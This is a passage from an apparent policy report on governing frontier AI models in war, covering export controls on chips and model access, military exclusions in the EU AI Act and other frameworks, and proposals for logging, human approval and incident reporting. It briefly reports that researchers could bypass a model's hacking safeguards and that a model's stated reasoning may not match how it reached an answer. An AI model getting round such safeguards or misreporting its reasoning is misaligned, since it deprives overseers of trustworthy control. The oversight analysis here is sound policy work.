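In May 2025, shortly before exporters had to comply, the head of the bureau told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. 4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the bureau formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Lawyers often date the rule's repeal to May 2025 instead.

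The rule that removed it dealt with rented chips. American law already banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

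"Significant" means a combined performance score above 12 million. Nvidia's older A100 chip scores about 5,000, so it takes about 2,400 A100s to reach the threshold. Loading the open-weight Kimi K3 takes about 20, less than 1 per cent of that number. The score adds up all such customers at a site, so the rule could still affect a small user. But it is much better suited to stopping a rival from training a new frontier model in a rented data centre than to stopping its army from running a model it already has.

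*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are one such chokepoint because, unlike weights, they can't be downloaded.

### Is using a model an export?

The US government briefly treated two models as controlled goods. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. Officials had heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards against hacking. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, relaying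 a Reuters report).

Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos on 26 June and withdrew the order altogether on 30 June.

The order's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the bureau had concluded in three opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument from the bureau's regulations. Someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, so the developer has not "released" them. Handing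 over the weights would probably count as a release.

The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this. But people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations still do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, but less so for a company that sends millions of questions to copy the model.

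A customer with staff in Canada sued over the order, but Lutnick withdrew it a week later, so the question remains unsettled. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would explicitly let the bureau regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau does not yet have this power.

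### Rules on military users, weapons and expert help

Lutnick relied partly on a rule that lets the bureau inform a company by letter that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. A related rule covers some exports to ordinary armed forces. These rules suit general-purpose models better than 4E091 did because they depend on who will use the item and for what, so officials do not need to estimate a model's military value from its size. However, the exporter has to know who the real customer is. Lutnick avoided that problem by applying the order to every foreigner, for which Mayer Brown found no precedent.

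The stricter US Munitions List covers weapons and the software and technical data directly related to them. If a contractor fine-tuned a commercial model to guide a missile, the adapted version would probably belong on the list, however little computing the fine-tuning took, but the original model would not. A model adapted to summarise intercepted calls is harder to classify, because a police force or a call centre might want a similar model.

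American law also restricts technical assistance. An engineer who helps a foreign army build a model into a missile may need the State Department's approval, even if the army downloaded the weights legally. This is one of the few controls that could still matter for open-weight models, because an army may have the weights but lack the engineers to adapt them. It would do little against China, which has plenty of its own engineers.

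### Why an international listing is unlikely

If only the United States controls exports of model weights, foreign developers can still sell theirs. Countries usually coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items and then apply them through national law. The lists are not legally binding, and each state makes its own licensing decisions.

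Any member, including Russia, can block a new entry. China is not a member, so a listing would not bind the country that publishes the strongest open-weight models. The lists also generally exempt public-domain software and technology, so open weights would probably fall outside them. Members would still have to agree on a threshold for closed models.

An earlier attempt to control hacking tools is a discouraging precedent for model weights. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their control list in 2013, and security researchers objected that the wording could require licences for sharing the information they needed to fix flaws. Members narrowed the controls in 2017. A few like-minded governments could agree on matching rules for weights much faster, but those rules would cover fewer suppliers.

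### Stolen weights

The bureau itself warned in 2025 that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. Licensing only restrains people who apply for a licence, so its value depends on how well developers secure their weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the US research institute RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should be able to stop.

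| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking services |
| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations |

Security levels 4 and 5 matter most for a military norm because the most likely thief is a foreign intelligence service. RAND expected that reaching level 5 would take years and require government help.

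There is little public evidence on how secure developers are. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company, so it fell short of level 4. Its security may have improved since. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in November, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, that Washington must treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to them as a business decision. This is sensible because a company has little commercial reason to pay for defences against a foreign state's best hackers. It would also do more than another licensing rule to keep weights from a rival's army, since a legitimate developer is already unlikely to send that army its best model.

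### Is control worth the cost?

Hacking ability is the strongest reason to control some weights. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that selected organisations could repair their own software before attackers had a similar tool. In a June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them in practice. A delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems.

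Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the legal case for control, arguing that export law has always covered software and other intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the sort of dual-use item it was meant for. This is right in principle. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a licensing rule, while the June order cut off everyone who used Fable, including hospitals, banks and users in allied countries. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from a group of security researchers, accepts that states may regulate their companies but calls for a more grounded and transparent process.

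The process since June has not been very transparent. The administration now reviews new frontier models under a nominally voluntary framework that it has not published. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. An ally that cannot count on access has a good reason to adopt a Chinese open-weight model. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the review (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), so the government has kept the largest gap in the 2025 rule.

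Requiring a license to publish weights would close that gap, but it raises a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends free-speech protections in any licensing system. Licensing would also not restrict weights that foreign developers publish.

The most defensible control would be narrow and temporary. It would apply only to models that have shown unusual hacking ability in tests, require strong security wherever their weights are stored, and expire once comparable models are freely available. A general ban on exporting large models would mostly burden civilians and allies, and the delay it caused would make little difference to most military uses.

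### The exporting country's own forces

None of these controls would limit how the United States itself uses a model. Export law governs what foreigners receive, so the Pentagon could run a controlled model for any purpose its contracts and American law allow. Lutnick's order was meant to keep Mythos from Chinese and Russian military intelligence, but it did not restrict the National Security Agency, which has reportedly deployed Mythos.

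An export licence can influence the conduct of a foreign army that wants to buy. The United States could, for example, make a sale to an ally conditional on a legal review and human approval of every target. But the ally might reasonably object to stricter terms than the Pentagon accepts, and licence terms don't bind a rival that gets no licence.

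## Why does civilian AI governance leave out military use?

Civilian AI governance leaves out military use mainly because the bodies that write the rules have little authority over defence, and because governments don't want their own armies to face the scrutiny they accept for companies. This exclusion was easier to justify when armies bought their software from specialist contractors. Now a company can sell a model to a hospital and an adjusted version to a ministry of defence, and it may have to report a fatal fault only if it occurs at the hospital.

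### The exclusions, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed civilian law on AI. Article 2(3), in the 2024 text from the Council of the EU, excludes AI systems whose suppliers or users intend them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. If a system is sold for both military and civilian purposes, the Act still covers the system but not its military use. An army's use of a civilian product for military purposes is also excluded. During the negotiations, the legal advocacy group ECNL (2022) asked whether the exclusion would extend to peacekeeping and post-conflict stabilisation. The Act's list of definitions does not settle this, because it does not define "military".

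Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not AI models, which the Act treats separately. A system is the finished product, and a different chapter sets duties for developers of the general-purpose models inside such products. The drafters named both systems and models when they exempted scientific research, so the omission in Article 2(3) is unlikely to be loose wording.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, chose a blunter clause for its AI convention: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The exemption for national security is more qualified. A state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope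 of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), this exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity. An intelligence agency that transcribes phone calls would probably come under the security exemption and its human rights condition, while a targeting cell that uses the transcripts would be engaged in defence, which is outside the convention's scope.

The UN General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which the United States proposed in March 2024, also covers only systems "in the non-military domain". A Chinese resolution on building AI capacity had the same limit that July. In August 2025 the Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both restricted to non-military AI. The panel can therefore study how often language models invent facts in medical notes, but not in intelligence summaries. The Assembly's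 separate resolutions on military AI did not create a scientific panel.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI summit, is limited by its choice of subjects. The 2026 edition examines criminal misuse, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable models, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. It has no chapter on how armed forces use general-purpose models, although its findings on automation bias apply equally to targeting officers.

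*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exclusions like the EU's recur in national laws across its sample. The study itself left out defence because states often do not publish their military rules, so the absence of such rules from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Quartz reported a deal to vet companies' models before release and an agreement to convene the expert panel that later produced the International AI Safety Report. The declaration named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. Its signatories worried about people misusing models or losing control of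 them, but the declaration did not mention military use, including by the signatories' own armies.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model, to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments do not exempt government customers. Read literally, they cover a government edition of a model, because supplying it to an army is a deployment.

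The companies' safety commitments add little in practice for military customers, because each company sets its own thresholds and ordinary targeting work falls well below them. The commitments also let companies withhold some information from the public if they share more detail with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. For a military edition of a model, the home government is also the customer, so it may be receiving the details when its own conduct needs checking.

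The Paris summit of February 2025 produced separate civilian and military texts. About 60 countries, including China, signed the main statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined. A smaller group, mostly European, endorsed the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems, which neither the United States nor China signed. Its signatories promised not to let a weapon make life-and-death decisions while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The promise is weak because a weapon with one inattentive supervisor is not completely outside human control. Like the Geneva draft, the declaration covers only weapons.

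In New Delhi in February 2026, 89 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration with seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). A late draft has the same themes and does not mention military use (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Companies at the summit also promised to study how people use AI at work and to improve tests in under-represented languages. Better language tests could help an army that relies on machine translation, though the companies did not present them as having a military use.

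### Why governments drew the line there

The reasons are partly legal. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble calls international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe had even less choice because its founding statute excludes defence, as the European Commission (2025) pointed out when it proposed that the EU join the convention.

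The legal explanation is less convincing for the EU. The EU already regulates how its members buy defence equipment and how companies export dual-use items, so it can write rules for companies that sell to armies. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the national security exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law. Verfassungsblog traces the final wording to the last stages of negotiation, which suggests that it reflects a political bargain as well as a legal limit. Deferring to international law also leaves a gap, since the law of armed conflict does not directly require developers to do anything about their models.

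Secrecy is a better reason to leave out military use, because a civilian regulator that inspected a targeting system would need classified data, staff with security clearances and a government willing to let outsiders judge its operations. Few governments would agree to that, and a law that required it might never have passed.

Leaving out military use also makes it easier to get signatures. The New Delhi summit and the REAIM summit on military AI took place in the same month. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but neither endorsed the REAIM text, which attracted far fewer states. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because the New Delhi text contains almost no obligations, and the draft repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary. Leaving out military use also doesn't guarantee the support of major powers, since the United States refused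 to endorse a civilian text in Paris.

Finally, diplomats could point to forums that already existed, since the Geneva weapons talks and the first REAIM summit both predate the Bletchley summit. There is also a reasonable case for separate rules. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that as civilian advances gain military value, governments may restrict the movement of researchers, research and AI services. They want distinct rules for AI weapons partly to protect civilian science from such restrictions. But separate rules work only if the military ones cover the models that armies take from the civilian market, and so far they mostly do not.

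### One model, two customers

Critics object that the gap between civilian and military governance is widest where both markets use the same product. Khlaaf and colleagues called for further governance in 2024 because armed forces were already repurposing commercial models. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, reports the same worry about military products that enter civilian use. The Act applies once anyone uses a military system for civilian purposes, but Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that this is too late for regulators to examine fully how developers collected the data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence systems already must meet procurement and certification standards. Those standards may protect the army that buys the system, but they are not designed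 to inform a civilian regulator.

A hypothetical case shows where the EU's rules stop. A developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations and has sold it in the EU since September 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", so besides documenting the model, the developer must test it, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. The developer then retrains the model to refuse fewer requests and supplies this version to a member state's ministry of defence, which runs it on classified servers.

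When a developer adjusts its own model, the adjusted version probably still counts as the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that a developer's later changes belong to the original model's life cycle. A defence contractor that changes the model takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which here means more than 10²⁵ operations. If the model has 500 billion parameters, fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of military documents takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/3,000 of that threshold. The contractor could therefore remove most of the model's refusals without having to tell the EU anything about the change.

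Article 2(3) excludes systems and does not mention models, so the most natural reading is that the developer keeps its duties for the model while the duties for the ministry's finished system no longer apply. The ministry could answer that the Act must not affect its country's powers over national security. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

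| Duty | Commercial version | Ministry's version |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office | Applies | Probably covers the developer's changes, but not a contractor's |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Probably applies, though the developer may object that military data are secret |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Applies | Probably applies, but the developer may not see how the ministry uses it |
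| Secure the model against theft | Applies | Doubtful for a copy on the ministry's servers |
| Report serious incidents | Applies | Doubtful |
| Meet the rules for high-risk systems, such as human oversight | Applies to high-risk products once those rules take effect | Lapses |

### Who would learn of a fatal mistake?

Suppose a military analyst has the model translate an intercepted call. The model mistakes a baker's nickname for a commander's, and the resulting air strike kills the baker's family. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm such as a death. A similar translation error that killed a hospital patient would clearly qualify. But the Act doesn't cover the ministry's system, so the ministry's lawyers could argue that no reportable incident took place.

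The developer might disagree, but it can report only what it knows. If the ministry's arrangement resembles the one for Claude Gov, the developer cannot see the prompts and will learn of the mistake only if the ministry tells it. The Act does not require the ministry to tell the developer, and secrecy rules may forbid it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would then have nothing to investigate. Hospitals that use the commercial version to talk to patients would get no warning, although their version probably has the same fault.

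A warning is more likely to get from the hospital to the ministry. If a hospital discovers the fault and tells the developer, the developer must report a serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay. The ministry has no right to that report, but its contract can require the developer to notify it too. The ministry could also agree to tell the developer about faults it finds, leaving out operational details. For example, it could report that the model confuses nicknames with names in spoken Arabic without revealing anything about the strike.

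No other EU body is likely to fill the gap. The European Defence Fund pays for military AI projects, including an €18 million project on AI for settings with little data. But Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to track the systems afterwards. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the fund is for research and development and "does not go further than that".

### Is the split narrowing?

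Diplomats increasingly discuss civilian and military AI together, but the legal exclusions for military use remain. The REAIM Pathways, a military text, includes artificial general intelligence, a regular topic at the civilian summits. The United States and China have discussed human control of military operations alongside AI in general. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, which were also trying to protect their federal contracts. Even if those measures cover both civilian and military markets, outsiders cannot check them. The EU amended its AI Act in July, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Union, 2026) presents its changes as targeted fixes to help implement the Act, and its opening recitals do not propose revisiting the military exclusion.

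Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could go further. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will seek agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham proposed four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

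The central principle has no exception for armies, but the announcement does not mention armed forces or weapons. Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction. A compact along those lines would affect military use only indirectly, through the developers. The guardrail on incidents could in principle apply to the baker's case, because it covers what developers report, whoever the customer is. It would help only if the ministry had to tell the developer about the incident.

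Britain is well placed to ask for a military clause in the compact because it endorsed the REAIM Pathways. However, the United States, China, Russia and India, which are also in the G20, did not endorse them. Their membership would make a military clause valuable, but it is also the main reason to doubt that Britain will get one. The first evidence of whether the compact will reach military use should come from the standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20 meeting in Miami. If the standards require developers to test and report on every version they supply, including government editions, the compact could cover some of the models supplied to militaries without a military clause.

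## What commitments on frontier models in war have been proposed?

The most specific proposals on frontier models in war would bind only American forces. Congress has already ordered the Pentagon to assess the models it uses, and a Senate committee wants the Pentagon to record how software selects targets and to collect reports of failures. Proposals for states in general are vaguer, and the leading developers have no publicly known joint limit on military use. Requirements to keep records and run tests look most promising because they still apply when the Pentagon changes suppliers.

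### Proposals for states

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an expert body, at the 2023 REAIM summit. The commission's Strategic Guidance Report recommends ways to turn general principles into governance, technical and institutional measures, according to HCSS (2026), the think tank in The Hague that serves as the commission's secretariat. Five commissioners presented the report at the A Coruña summit, and the Pathways to Action refer to it. HCSS counts this as a direct contribution to policy, but endorsing a text that refers to the report does not commit a state to carrying out its recommendations.

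An HCSS workshop held the day before the summit explored a more practical tool, the RACI matrix. For each task, it lists who is responsible for doing it, who is accountable for the result, and who must be consulted or informed. If a developer updates a model that translates intercepted calls, for example, the developer might be responsible for testing the update and a named procurement official accountable for accepting it, with lawyers consulted and the targeting cell informed. If the cell later finds that the model confuses nicknames with names, the matrix should also show who must tell the developer, a job that may belong to no one under an arrangement like Claude Gov's.

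Boulanin's 2025 paper for the Commission's expert series, which does not represent the Commission's views, proposes a demanding requirement for weapons that use generative AI to adapt their plans. Developers and users would have to ensure that the weapon does not form sub-goals that depart from the commander's intentions, break international law or cause disproportionate harm. This addresses the central problem with agents, but the paper does not provide a way to prove that a weapon meets the requirement. Boulanin acknowledges that robust methods for evaluating the reliability of generative AI are lacking.

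The same paper gives a reason not to ban such models from weapons outright. A model that understands a whole scene, not just separate objects, might recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. But it might also miss a surrender because it handles the soldier's language badly. A state would need evidence about the particular weapon to tell which effect was larger.

Other proposals are further from being a text that states could sign. The United States and China have set up a dialogue and an incident channel but have published no limit on how their militaries use frontier models. Davidovic wants governments to limit how far removed human judgement may be from a strike. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would deal mainly with developers.

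### What Congress has already ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. Many speed up adoption, but several impose duties that apply to general-purpose models.

The most relevant provision is section 1533, which requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. The level of assessment must depend on the risk of the final use, so the same model should receive different scrutiny for drafting a memo than for nominating a target.

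The timetable is much less sensible. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, even though it aims to field new models within 30 days of release. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department, excluding systems used only for research or testing. An agent that helps 40 people plan strikes could therefore be exempt from the assessment required for an office chatbot with a million users. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

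Section 1513 concerns the security of AI systems, including insider threats and poisoned training data. It requires the Pentagon to extend its security framework to contractors, after weighing slower development against lower risk. Section 1535 creates a steering committee on advanced AI, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Its tasks include developing a strategy for preserving "appropriate human decision-making", but it has no budget or staff of its own and need only meet quarterly.

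### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The House and Senate committees took different approaches to the next act. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026 by 44 votes to 12, MeriTalk reported. This version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require the new policy to include procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and terminate each use of force. An earlier text from the same committee put this update directly after a section on deploying AI models rapidly.

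The Senate committee wrote much more of the policy itself. According to the Arms Control Association, its text would require that:

- human operators can supervise a system and intervene or terminate its operation;
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control;
- controllers receive adequate monitoring data;
- the system keeps records of "target selection data and logic";
- the Pentagon maintains a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

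*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that includes that phrase. Most of the amendment's text follows a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted the amendment, which is encouraging for supporters of a statute, though the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

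The duty to record "logic" is the most useful one for language models and the hardest to meet. Ordinary software can log the rule that put a lorry on a list, but a language model's explanation may not match how it actually reached its answer. A workable record would contain the prompt, the model version, the documents the agent opened, the tools it used and any changes a person made. An investigator could then at least see that the agent never opened the report about aid lorries.

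The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), in the version the committee sent to the full Senate on 15 June, also has separate sections on AI agents. One is headed "Establishing an ecosystem for use of artificial intelligence agents at scale and speed", and the next concerns security standards for them. Other headings mention sourcing requirements for AI outputs and a "functional bill of materials", which would presumably list a system's components. This could help with the traceability problem that Khlaaf and colleagues raised about commercial models.

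The Senate text would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee therefore did more to address weapons than surveillance, the two issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

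Negotiations have since produced a new bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually means the two chambers have agreed on a compromise. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final provision on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from the committees' drafts, so the Senate committee's terms are not a reliable guide to what becomes law.

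### Solomon's rules for language models

Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* proposes American rules specifically for large language models. Under these rules, a model could not independently initiate, approve or execute the use of force, the nomination or ranking of targets, changes to the rules of engagement, or plans in a crisis. It could advise on all of these, but a designated official would have to approve the advice before anyone used it. In strategic or crisis planning, that official would have to be at least a lieutenant colonel or equivalent, and would record the prompt, the output and a brief justification.

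The rules cover much more than targeting. Any AI-generated propaganda would first need two levels of human review, and a deepfake would need written authorisation for a specific operation. Every model would be tested before deployment for leaks of sensitive data, misuse of its tools and manipulation through hostile prompts. A new Military AI Oversight Committee could carry out surprise inspections, suspend systems and publish reports. It would also keep every output for at least five years, linked to a supervising person.

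Solomon's rules apply to advice as well as weapons, so they fill the gap in Directive 3000.09 better than the bills do. Some details need more work. A model that failed an escalation test would lose its approval immediately, but the proposal sets no pass mark. The war games also showed how much a simulation's rules can affect the result. The oversight committee would be "independent" but would sit under the Department of Defense.

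One proposed requirement is that models in military settings be trained on vetted, "pre-cleared and classified" data. Taken literally, this would rule out every current frontier model, since developers train them largely on public text. The requirement would be much easier to meet if it covered only the data that the military adds through fine-tuning or document searches.

### What developers could promise

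Developers could agree on common red lines for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all used contract language about both, although only Anthropic's proposed terms were a flat ban. A surveillance clause could rule out deliberate mass monitoring of a country's own people, including with data bought from brokers. A weapons clause could forbid a model from directing a weapon until tests of that weapon had met an error rate agreed in advance. The weapons clause would need regular revision as models improve.

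Developers could also disclose more about the government editions of their models. Much of what the public knows about these editions came out only through the lawsuits brought by Anthropic and The Intercept. A developer could publish a one-page statement for each edition without revealing any military operation. It would list which safeguards differ from the commercial version, whether the developer can see prompts, who can suspend a user, and whether anyone outside the chain of command checks for misuse.

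The third possible promise is to test the version that the customer receives. This matters more now that the Pentagon is deploying what Vincent calls "military-tuned" frontier models. A test report would have to identify the exact version, its filters and its tools, because an agent that can query a targeting database may fail in ways that the same model in a chat window cannot.

The table compares these ideas with the proposals for governments.

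| Proposal | Who is bound | What it regulates | Who checks | Covers agents? | Works for a model with civilian and military customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulanin's requirement on sub-goals | Developers and users of weapons | System | The developers and users | Yes, inside weapons | Yes, but only for the military system |
| Section 1533 (already law) | The Pentagon | Model and use | A Pentagon team, which briefs Congress | Yes, but surely only above 500 users | Yes, because risk depends on the use |
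| Senate committee's 2027 text | The Pentagon | System and use | The Pentagon's testing office | Probably, if they affect the use of force | Mostly, though developers have few direct duties |
| Solomon's rules | US armed forces | Mainly use, plus training data | A new committee within the Pentagon | Yes | Not if the rule on training data is taken literally |
| Common red line | Developers that join | Use | Developers, where they can see the use | Yes | Yes, through the military contract |
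| Disclosure of government editions | Developers | Model and system | The public, in part | If the statement lists tools | Yes |
| Tests of the version supplied | Developers and the buyer | Model and system | The buyer or a cleared outside tester | If testers include the tools | Yes |

### Records and incident reports

The strongest proposal for armed forces would combine the Senate committee's incident repository with Solomon's logs. Nobody would have to decide in advance whether a model is a weapon. If an analyst's translation later contributed to a strike, the record would already exist, and investigators could search for the same error in other cases.

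The Pentagon could afford to store a record of every prompt, but nobody could read them all. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users sent ten prompts on each of 250 working days a year, the Pentagon would hold about 21 billion records after five years. At five kilobytes each, they would take up roughly 106 terabytes, less than 1 per cent of what the Israeli military kept on Microsoft's Dutch servers. Auditors who sampled one record in 10,000 would still have 1,700 to examine every working day.

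Auditors could read far fewer prompts by concentrating on targeting and crisis planning, and by keeping office prompts only for later searches. A narrower audit would also reduce the danger that a complete archive of military prompts would attract spies.

A more serious weakness is that the Pentagon would be checking itself. The Senate text gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. When the Pentagon waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon, section 1061 of the 2026 act already requires it to tell the defence committees within 30 days, in an unclassified document that may have a classified annex. The same procedure would suit serious failures of language models. For example, the Pentagon would have to tell lawmakers if a translation fault had affected targeting, but it could keep the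 location of the strike in the annex.

### Testing and the fear of falling behind

Testing the delivered version of a model is the best proposal that involves both the developer and the armed force, since each has information the other lacks. Opponents can argue that restraint by one side helps its rival. For example, China could gain an advantage if its army downloads a new model and uses it the same day while the Pentagon waits for test results.

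This is a real drawback, but its size depends on the test. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed one in December 2026. A two-week test would use up about 15 per cent of that lead, and American staff would keep using their previous model in the meantime. China's army also has to adapt a model, connect it to its data and train people to use it. Chinese military researchers have raised some of the same worries about reliability, so it is misleading to assume an opponent that uses every model immediately.

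A bad model can also lose the advantage that speed was supposed to bring. If an update ranks decoys above real launchers, an army that skips the test will waste missiles on the decoys. The argument for speed is much stronger in an emergency, such as when an enemy has found a way to fool the current software. A commander should then be able to field an update after a shorter test, provided that Congress is notified and the exception has an end date. Similarly, Basumallik and colleagues propose that the Pentagon report any extension of a weapons waiver beyond the period it first announced.

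### A common red line

In Anthropic's dispute, one company's restraint benefited competitors that accepted looser terms. A red line shared by the leading developers would address this weakness.

A joint commitment is meant to prevent that, but a single company can break it. If five suppliers each had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the commitment, and decided independently, the chance that all five would keep it is only about 33 per cent. The Pentagon could also turn to an American open-weight model, though this would set it back by some months. A joint commitment would probably give developers more time, but not a lasting veto.

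Competition law is another obstacle, because American courts can treat an agreement among rivals to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against defence lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused court appointments until the city raised their fees. Developers would have a better case, since they would be turning down revenue instead of demanding more. They could lower the risk further by each adopting a published standard independently, though such an informal arrangement would be easier to abandon.

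The risk of helping a foreign rival is some reason not to limit weapons, but very little reason not to limit domestic surveillance, because China's army gains nothing if the Pentagon does not track American protesters. Domestic surveillance is therefore the best subject for a shared red line and the easiest limit for Congress to enact without weakening the armed forces abroad.
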